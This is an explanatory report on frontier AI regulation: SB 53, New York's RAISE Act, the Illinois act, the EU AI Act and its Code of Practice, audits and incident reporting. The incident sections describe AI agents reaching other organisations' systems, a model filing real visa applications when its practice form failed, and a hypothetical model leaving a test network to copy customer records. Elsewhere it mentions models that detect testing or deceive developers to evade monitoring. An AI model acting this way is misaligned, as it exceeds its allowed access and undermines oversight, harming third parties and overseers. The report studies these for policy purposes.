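# Regulatory Tools for Frontier AI: Transparency Rules, Audits, Sandboxes, the Assurance Industry and Whistleblower Protection

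## What the tools are for and how they fit together

Regulatory tools for frontier AI let governments and the public find out what the most capable AI systems can do and how well their developers control the dangers. They include requirements to publish safety documents and report incidents, audits by outside experts, supervised trials known as regulatory sandboxes, a commercial market in AI testing and certification, and legal protection for employees who report risks. Most of these tools are new. California enacted its frontier AI statute, SB 53, in September 2025, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported.

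The tools respond to a gap in information: a company that trains a frontier model knows what its tests found and what went wrong during development, while regulators, customers and the public see only the finished product and whatever documents the company releases. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that these documents rarely reveal the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Terms of service also often prohibit outsiders from doing their own safety research. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a legal safe harbour for this work, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

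Some of the secrecy is justified. A detailed account of how a model might help someone make a pathogen would itself help that person, and training methods are trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues therefore hold that publication alone cannot close the gap and that independent experts need confidential access. The gap also exists partly because developers often do not know how people use their models or what harm follows, especially when anyone can download the model and run it elsewhere. Companies cannot publish information they never gathered, so outside testing and incident reports have to supply it.

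### Which models count as frontier models

A foundation model is an AI model that learns from a broad body of data and can serve many different purposes, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier if it trails the best by no more than a year on a broad set of general tests. This definition tracks what people worry about, but a company can apply it only after training a model, and experts disagree about which tests to trust. Legislators have therefore mostly defined frontier models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them.

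Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, over and over until its outputs fit the training data, and each adjustment costs computation. A common rule of thumb for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

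That hypothetical model would fall between the two best-known legal thresholds. California defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. The EU's threshold is ten times lower. According to *Article 51* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, which shows the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk, meaning a risk particular to the most advanced models and large enough to matter across the EU market. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, and it may change the threshold.

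In the AI Act's preamble, EU lawmakers describe computation as one of the relevant approximations of capability (AI Act Service Desk, *Recital 111*). They also note that developers must reserve computing power well before training starts, so they know early whether they will cross the threshold (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*). Bommasani and colleagues add that whoever runs the data centre could in principle check the computation figure. It is hard for anyone else to verify, whereas outsiders may be able to reproduce the results of risk tests.

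The same report lists the weaknesses of a computation threshold. A fixed number ages quickly because better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation. Developers now also use a lot of computation while the model is answering, which a count of training operations misses, and the count doesn't measure how many people use the model or for what. The report concludes that a computation threshold works best as an easy first filter for deciding whom to look at more closely, and that lawmakers should not use it alone. California added a second filter by placing its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But the report also warns about thresholds based on company size, because small firms can build very influential models.

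The EU already faces the problem of an ageing threshold. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite requests from experts and member governments. California's statute requires a state department to recommend changes to its definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

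### Evaluation, audit, assurance and certification

People use the terms evaluation, audit, assurance, certification and accreditation loosely, but the differences affect what a reader can conclude from a document. An evaluation measures what a model can do, or tends to do, under set conditions. An audit compares a developer's claims, systems or practices with stated criteria and ends in a finding. Assurance is the wider work of measuring, checking and communicating whether an AI system deserves trust, and it includes evaluations and audits. Certification is a formal statement by a recognised body that something meets a standard. Accreditation is recognition that an assessor is competent to do the work.

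Financial accounting is a fair comparison. A listed company draws up its own accounts. Counting the stock in its warehouse produces a number but no judgement, much as an evaluation does. An outside auditor then samples the invoices, compares the accounts with accounting standards and signs an opinion, which investors can rely on without seeing the invoices themselves. A check by the company's own finance team is first-party, one by an accountant whom a bank sends before lending is second-party, and one by the independent auditor is third-party.

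The comparison is weakest on standards. Accountants have long-established rules for what counts as revenue. But *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil society group in Washington, notes that it is still hard to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor intends, and that there is little agreement on the key risks.

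Definitions of "third party" also vary. Bommasani and colleagues class contractors hired by the developer as second parties, and reserve "third-party" for assessors with no commercial or contractual ties to it. Most outside testing that involves privileged access to frontier models is done under contract with the developer, so much of what companies call third-party testing would not qualify under this definition.

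### One claim, followed through the tools

Suppose a developer states that its new model cannot materially help a novice build a biological weapon. "Materially" implies a comparison with what the same novice could do with a search engine and a library. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes this baseline by excluding information that is already public in much the same form. "Cannot" may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or that it has the knowledge but its safeguards stop users from getting it. In 2025 developers were already moving towards the second meaning. That April, OpenAI warned that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and in May Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

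The process starts with disclosure by the developer. SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework explaining how it sets and assesses the thresholds at which a capability could pose a catastrophic risk. When it releases a model, it must also summarise its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The public therefore gets a summary written by the developer, which has the most to gain from making it reassuring. The law also allows redactions to protect trade secrets and public safety, and where weapons are involved, these may cover the details a sceptic wants to see.

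An auditor, if the developer admits one, can check the summary's claims directly. A natural test is to give one group of novices the model and another group only the internet, then compare how far each gets with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. If the claim rests on safeguards, the auditor tries to defeat them. The auditor can also check whether the summary matches the company's internal results. Brundage and colleagues report that outside testing of this general kind, by the British and American governments, identified safety problems before release, which developers then addressed. Such testing is limited by the access auditors get and by the models themselves, which can often detect that they are being tested and might behave differently in use. Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels, to show how much confidence a given audit can support.

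An employee may know something that neither document contains. For example, a biologist on the testing team may have seen a worse result that never reached the summary. SB 53 bars the developer from punishing her for telling the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior if assessing or managing such risks is part of her job and she has reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger or that it has broken the statute. Her evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on what the developer chose to show the auditor. But getting it takes luck, because someone has to notice the discrepancy and be willing to report it.

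A regulator may then act. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. The ban on false statements also covers smaller frontier developers, but they do not face this penalty. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The tools depend on one another here, because good faith is much harder to claim once an auditor's report or an employee's warning is on file. The statute does not limit a model's capabilities, so a developer that truthfully describes a dangerous model and follows its own framework complies with the law.

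The European Commission has more direct powers. Since August 2026, it can evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

A regulatory sandbox doesn't fit naturally into this sequence. In a sandbox, a firm tries out a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with certain rules waived. A start-up selling diagnostic software to hospitals might enter one to learn how medical and AI rules apply to its product before committing to a launch, and the regulator learns from watching. Because sandboxes are meant for learning and market entry, the EU's AI Act covers them in a chapter on support for innovation, separate from its chapter on general-purpose models. A sandbox could produce useful facts about a frontier model in one setting,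 such as a hospital, but it would be a poor way to find out whether the weapons claim is true.

### Two traditions of AI audit

The phrase "AI audit" covers two activities with little in common. The older one examines single-purpose systems that make or shape decisions about people, such as software that ranks job applicants, which a New York City law covers. The auditor checks whether the tool selects men and women, or members of different racial groups, at different rates. The possible harm is familiar from discrimination law, and the auditor can calculate the rates from records of past decisions.

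Scrutiny of frontier developers for severe risks has none of these three advantages. A general-purpose model has no single use against which to judge it. Auditors have no long record of the feared events, such as a mass-casualty attack or a model escaping its developer's control. And much of the risk lies outside the product. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its security against theft, its internal use of unreleased models and how it makes safety decisions. They call this work "upstream" because faults in a frontier model pass into the many products that other companies build on it, and they expect checks on particular uses to continue downstream.

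EU law has a similar division. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Applying evidence from one tradition to the other therefore requires care. If employers ignore a hiring law because it lets them decide for themselves whether it applies, that is a warning to anyone drafting a scope clause for frontier developers, but it is not evidence about whether an auditor could detect a dangerous capability.

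### "Trust but verify"

California's Governor, Gavin Newsom, commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047, a contested AI safety bill. The report's central idea is "trust but verify". Developers understand their models better than anyone else, so policy should draw on their expertise and let them explain how they manage risk, but other people must be able to check their claims. Developers give their explanations in published documents, and outside evaluators and employees with whistleblower protection provide the check.

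Bommasani and colleagues base the case for verification largely on history. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies funded public statements stressing doubt. Researchers at ExxonMobil projected global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, but the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. The report explicitly does not attribute the same motives to AI developers. Some readers of the draft still objected to the comparison, because AI companies already publish safety frameworks and test results voluntarily. That is a reasonable point about the companies' character, but the argument applies whenever the party with a commercial interest in the answer also holds nearly all the evidence, whatever its character.

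Another objection is that disclosure can become a substitute for action, which some scholars call "transparency washing". The report concedes that transparency does not by itself guarantee accountability or remedy harm. In response, it recommends that disclosures be made public wherever possible, so that journalists and researchers can use them, and that governments plan in advance how they will use the information.

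*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put the approach into practice, presents it as a way out of a dilemma. Governments may lock in rules that do not work if they regulate early, or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this choice by producing evidence for later laws, and New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. The study also describes SB 53 as empowering public bodies to verify what companies claim, which seems generous given the statute's wording. One state office receives risk summaries and incident reports, and the Attorney General can sue, but the statute does not let either of them test a model or order an audit. Most verification in California therefore depends on auditors whom the developer has agreed to admit and employees willing to come forward.

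## What developers must publish

An auditor or an employee can expose a false claim about a model only if the developer has made a definite claim. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to put some claims in writing. Every company that trains a frontier model must publish a short report when it releases one, and the largest companies must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. New York and Illinois have copied most of California's wording. The EU also requires a lot of documentation, but most of it goes to regulators and business customers rather than the public.

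### Who California's law covers

Under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a foundation model on which it has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations, even if it never releases the model. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a model that initially took 9 × 10^25 operations exceeds the threshold if its developer uses another 2 × 10^25 to fine-tune it. The wording is less clear about a company that fine-tunes another developer's model, because it doesn't settle whether the original developer's computation counts towards that company's total.

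A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. A small laboratory owned by a big corporation therefore counts as large, but a start-up with billions in investment and few sales does not, even if its model is just as capable. A start-up whose sales pass $500 million in mid-2026 becomes large only in January 2027.

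Earlier versions of the bill were broader. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, lawmakers responded to opposition by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers, so only the Legislature can now change the definitions.

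### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of SB 53's safety duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". The California Legislature defined it as a foreseeable and material risk that the way a company builds, stores, uses or releases a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

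- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government. It also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share value does not count as property loss. The exclusion for public information applies only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer cannot rely on a rival's chatbot giving the same answer.

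These limits exclude some serious harms. A million small frauds enabled by a model would fall outside the definition whatever the total loss, because no single incident would come near $1 billion. If a criminal gang used a model to write malware but ran the attack itself, the cyberattack clause wouldn't apply, because it covers only cases where the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Help with a biological weapon counts whether or not humans are in charge. Developers may assess wider risks, but SB 53 doesn't require them to.

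### The safety framework

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes its approach to ten topics. The central topics are how the developer sets capability thresholds and tests for them, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews the test results and safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. The developer must also describe how it uses third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards.

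The framework must also describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering, how it responds to critical safety incidents, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight. It must cover internal governance, the use of national and international standards, and the criteria for updating the framework itself.

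Suppose a developer writes that a model reaches the developer's biological threshold when novices using it complete twice as many steps of a harmless laboratory task as novices with only the internet, and that it will release such a model only with specified filters. SB 53 would require the developer to follow that figure and use those filters. But the statute doesn't set a figure, a test or a maximum level of risk. It also doesn't plainly require outside testing. A developer must describe how it approaches the use of third parties, and one that hardly uses them could apparently comply by saying so.

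The developer must review the framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A voluntary framework would not require the developer to disclose or explain such a change. However, the developer can still weaken the framework without anyone's approval.

### The model report, redactions and false statements

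Developers must publish a model report, which SB 53 calls a transparency report, before or at the same time as they release a new frontier model. Smaller frontier developers have to give only basic information: their website, a way to contact them, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments, including the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps they took under their framework. They may include all this in a longer document, such as the system cards that many developers already publish.

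The report may come out on the day of release, so the law guarantees outsiders no time to examine it while the developer could still easily change course. The duty to publish applies only when the developer makes a model available to others for purposes beyond development or evaluation. A company could use its most capable model internally for months, to write code or run research, without publishing a report on it, although large developers must send the state confidential summaries of their internal-use risk assessments. The duty also covers "substantially modified" versions of existing models, but each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial, which gives it considerable discretion over products it updates often.

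Under SB 53, a developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The law does not require a state official to approve redactions or compare the redacted and full versions. The five-year rule matters mainly in a later dispute, because the full text should still exist as evidence.

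SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a developer manages that risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their framework. On its face, the ban is not limited to the documents the law requires, so it would also cover a blog post or an executive's testimony on the company's behalf. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which protects a developer that tested honestly but later turns out to have missed something.

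### New York and Illinois

Governor Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's Governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment brought the act much closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the original version identified large developers by computation, and the amendment replaced this with California's $500 million revenue test. Illinois's Governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes as largely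 modelled on the other two.

All three statutes use the 10^26 threshold, the same revenue test and the same definition of catastrophic risk, including its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Their frameworks cover the same ten topics. The statutes differ in timing and in a few additions.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
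| Model report required from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | No date of its own; the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how it "handles" each topic | How it "approaches" each topic |
| Format of risk summaries | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Machine-readable |
| Registration by large developers | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
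| Outside audit of compliance | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |

New York made the more important changes to the publication duties. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, which would make a page of generalities harder to defend. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Large developers must register with this office, name their main owners and contribute to its costs, and the office will publish a list of registrants. The office may make rules, and it may consider adding reporting or publication requirements where it finds that these would help safety and transparency. It could therefore write a rule if developers' documents prove too thin, whereas California's Legislature would have to pass another law.

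The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires machine-readable risk summaries "to facilitate verification of model claims". Software could then compare results across models without anyone having to copy figures from long PDF files. The comparison will still be no more reliable than the figures, and the act does not require developers to run the same tests.

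The Illinois dates also leave a gap. Large developers must apparently publish model reports from January 2027, when the act takes effect, but the reports must summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois will not require until 2028. The gap should matter little, since developers covered in Illinois will usually have a framework already because California requires one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers release frontier models nationwide. This seems right for published documents, since one framework written with New York's level of detail and one set of machine-readable summaries could satisfy all three states.

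### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act applies to many more companies, because its basic duties cover providers of general-purpose models on the EU market wherever they are based, including those whose models are far from the frontier. Providers must document their models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

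Providers must prepare two files. One is for regulators, who can ask for it, and covers the model's design and size, how the provider trained it, where the data came from, and how much computation and energy the training used. The other goes to downstream firms, which build the model into their own products. For example, a business that sells recruitment software built on a licensed language model has its own legal duties, and it cannot meet them without knowing what the model can do and where it tends to fail. Companies that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights public, do not have to prepare these files unless the model poses systemic risk.

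The summary of training data is the only one of these documents that the Act requires every provider to publish. Its main readers are authors, publishers and other rights holders who want to know whether a developer may have used their work. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be comprehensive but not technically detailed, for example by listing the main collections of data. A newspaper could learn from the summary that a developer had used a large archive of web pages, but perhaps not which of the newspaper's articles were in the archive.

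Providers of models with systemic risk must also test their models, including by deliberately attacking them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents. According to Xinhua's summary, the risks they must address include cybersecurity, loss of human control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The last two have no counterpart in SB 53, and the EU's definition of systemic risk sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage.

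However, the Act does not itself require a provider to publish its safety framework or risk assessments. A reader in Paris who wants to know how an American developer tests whether its models could help with biological weapons will have to rely mostly on what California law requires the developer to publish, or on what it releases voluntarily.

### The Code of Practice

A duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks gives companies little practical guidance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published on 10 July 2025, turns the Act's general duties into specific commitments. Thirteen independent experts, by the count in Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), drew it up after consulting companies and other interested groups.

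The Code has three chapters. The Transparency chapter includes a standard form that providers can use to record the information the Act requires. The Copyright chapter sets out practical ways to meet the duty to have a copyright policy. Both chapters are meant for all providers of general-purpose models.

The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few providers whose models pose systemic risk, and it resembles SB 53 in outline. A signatory writes a safety framework, identifies and analyses the risks of each model, and decides in advance how much risk it will accept. It then applies safeguards to stay within that limit and writes a report on the model. The important difference from California is that the framework and model report go to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, and signatories need to publish summarised versions only where this is necessary to assess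 or reduce systemic risk.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies that do not sign have the same legal duties. Signing makes it easier to prove compliance, because the European Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have accepted the Code as an adequate means of doing so. Companies that do not sign must show compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The FAQ also acknowledged that signatories might need time to put some measures in place, such as those on cybersecurity, because the Code had come out only weeks before the duties took effect on 2 August 2025.

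Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories and noted that Meta had refused. By September 2026, the Commission's list showed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Mistral AI and most of the leading American developers, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta and the best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, were still absent, which means that some of the most important publishers of downloadable models have made no commitment under the Code.

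### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, providers had legal duties that the Commission could not enforce. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the powers that the AI Office gained on 2 August 2026. The office can now demand documents and information, obtain access to models to evaluate them, order corrective measures and fine providers. It also opened a complaints channel for downstream firms that think a model provider's technical documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity is inadequate. These firms are well placed to notice poor documentation because they need it to build their products.

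A separate set of amendments to the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that it generally makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with some exceptions such as law enforcement. The same office can now examine both a company's model and the chatbot the company builds on it. The Omnibus also adds powers to inspect premises and accept binding commitments.

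On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He had found the Office very cooperative during the first year, and he reads the requests as a sign that it now expects providers to have checked whether their models fall under the rules, drafted the documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, even companies that refused to sign the Code are now measured against it.

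Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name the recipients (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish trade blog TIC's en la Web and so a weaker source, puts the number of providers at more than thirty. It adds that the copyright questions went especially to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published a summary of their training data. If the blog is right, some providers had ignored the simplest public duty in the Act for a year.

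The Commission began to speak more firmly in September, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had gained access to other organisations' systems. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as saying that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could in extreme cases restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-October the AI Office was investigating the two companies over the incidents and that lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reached.

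The Office's capacity is a more practical limit. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). A unit of that size can read the safety documents of the few frontier developers, but it would struggle to test all their claims independently while also supervising dozens of other providers.

### Standards that developers write for themselves

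The three American statutes let each developer write most of its own safety standard and then require the developer to follow it. The EU's Code leaves less to the company, but a signatory still decides how much risk is acceptable. Legislators could instead have written the standard themselves, as they often do for cars or drinking water, by naming the tests a model must pass and the results that would bar its release.

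The main argument for this design is that nobody knows enough to write a good fixed standard. Developers have the models, the test results and most of the specialists. Their methods also change quickly, and a law that had named particular tests in 2024 would now require several that no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's earlier AI safety bill, he wrote that regulation had to keep pace with the technology. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 quotes that message and calls the new bill a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to make the largest developers safe and accountable. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a generally pro-market think tank, compares the three state laws and also considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes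 faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

The design also gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. In SB 53's findings, the Legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks, but said that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. Before 2026, a company could quietly abandon its framework without breaking any AI safety law. Now California can penalize a large developer for doing so, or for never writing a framework.

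The objection is that a weak promise is easy to keep. Suppose one large developer promises to withhold any model that doubles a novice's success at a specified laboratory task, while another promises to "consider appropriate mitigations" if it becomes concerned about biological risk. If both release the same dangerous model, the first has broken its framework and may have to pay a penalty, while the second has probably complied. A lawyer advising either company on the next revision of its framework would recommend the vaguer wording.

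SB 53 penalises a developer that achieves less safety in practice than it promised, but it sets no minimum for what the developer must promise. A company that is unsure how much safety it will achieve can therefore protect itself by promising less. The penalty makes promises more reliable, but it also makes ambitious promises riskier for the developer.

Several pressures still discourage developers from writing weak frameworks. Frameworks are public, so customers, journalists and rival companies can compare them, and a developer that weakens its own has to justify the change in writing. The ban on misleading statements limits how far a company can advertise strict safety while promising little in its framework. New York's requirement for detail should make empty wording riskier, if the state's new office is willing to enforce it. Most of these pressures depend on somebody reading the documents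 closely and caring about what they find. The pressures are weakest for a developer with little reputation to lose.

The EU has a more direct answer. Its Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to keep their promises and also to assess and mitigate that risk, whatever their frameworks contain. In the notation above, this adds a second condition, *c* ≥ *m*, where *m* is the level of mitigation that the Act requires, so a developer could faithfully follow a weak framework and still break the law.

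But the Act does not give *m* a value. The Code helps because it describes good practice in some detail, though companies helped shape that too. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reported that Virkkunen recommended it to providers partly on the ground that it was "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and suited their needs. In a disputed case, the AI Office would have to decide what counts as enough mitigation and defend that judgement against a company that knows its own model far better than the Office does.

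## Reporting incidents and risks to governments

Incident reports raise the same concerns about dangerous details and trade secrets as published safety documents, and reporting quickly makes those concerns more serious. If a developer finds that its model broke into an outside company, the software flaw the model used may still be unfixed, and an account written within days will often be wrong in places. A government office can take an early, incomplete report in confidence, warn others who have the same flaw, and compare the report with those from rival developers. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe such systems as a way for companies, users and victims to inform the institutions that oversee AI products. But when reports are confidential, outsiders cannot see whether the office does anything useful with them.

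The rules differ most on which events a developer must report. Suppose a developer asks an unreleased model to find weaknesses in a practice network, but the model leaves it, exploits a flaw in another company's server and copies customer records. Nobody is hurt, and an engineer notices the traces in the logs six weeks later.

### The break-in under state law

California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53*, a law firm's guide to the statute, lists four kinds:

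- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

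The developer would probably not have to report the break-in. The model took customer records, not weights, nobody was injured, and the harm was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk. The fourth category could apply only if the model had falsified its logs to hide what it did, and not if the developer had set up the test to provoke such deception.

If an incident qualifies, the developer has 15 days from discovery to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another public safety agency within 24 hours. The duty covers all frontier developers, but only large ones face a penalty for failing to report. Members of the public can also send reports, so the owner of the server could file one if it knew which model was responsible.

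SB 53 allows the office to pass reports to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. It exempts the reports from California's public records law and, from 2027, requires the office to publish an anonymised summary each year. It does not require the office to investigate, or the developer to notify the company whose records the model copied.

New York shortens the deadline to 72 hours and directs reports to the new office in its Department of Financial Services. It took most of its wording from California, so its law probably would not cover the break-in either. Illinois also requires incident reports, as the American Enterprise Institute notes. Neither the New York law nor the Illinois law applies until January 2027.

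### The EU's graded deadlines

The EU's Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines according to the kind of harm. They run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start them.

| Harm involving the model | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
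| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The break-in fits the second row if the AI Office considers it serious. A signatory would have five days to report it to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. It would then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. For developers that have not signed the Code, the only deadline is the AI Act's "without undue delay".

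The AI Office can follow up on a report using the enforcement powers it gained in August 2026, so a report in Brussels can have much greater consequences than one in California. But the model in this example was unreleased, and the server may have been in Ohio, so it is unclear whether the Act would apply.

### The federal demand of October 2026

Until October 2026, the Trump administration relied on voluntary cooperation from AI companies. On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted visa applications through the department's website, one in May and nineteen in August. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but found the real form when the copy failed to load.

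According to a State Department official cited in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), the model used a public form and did not hack any of the department's systems, and the department processed none of the applications. The White House, however, called this and related episodes "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems", which suggests an intrusion into government networks.

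On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force formed the previous month, announced that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. (The administration now calls advanced AI "super intelligence", or SI.) The demand, which the Force called "not optional", covers every AI company, with no threshold for computation or revenue. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described it as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over these firms.

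The demand is probably not legally binding. The Force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Its statement did not define an incident or name a penalty, and the Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The statement invoked the accord that leading developers signed in September, but President Trump has described that accord only as "morally binding".

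Companies still have practical reasons to comply. The Force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of building the reporting system. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that he has threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that do not cooperate. Firmer rules may also follow, because the Force has until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology.

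Three federal agencies, NIST (standards), NSA (signals intelligence) and CISA (cybersecurity), published a more careful definition on 16 October. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent (a system that acts on its own towards a goal) takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. The definition covers actions during development, evaluation or use, whether or not they affect anyone outside the company.

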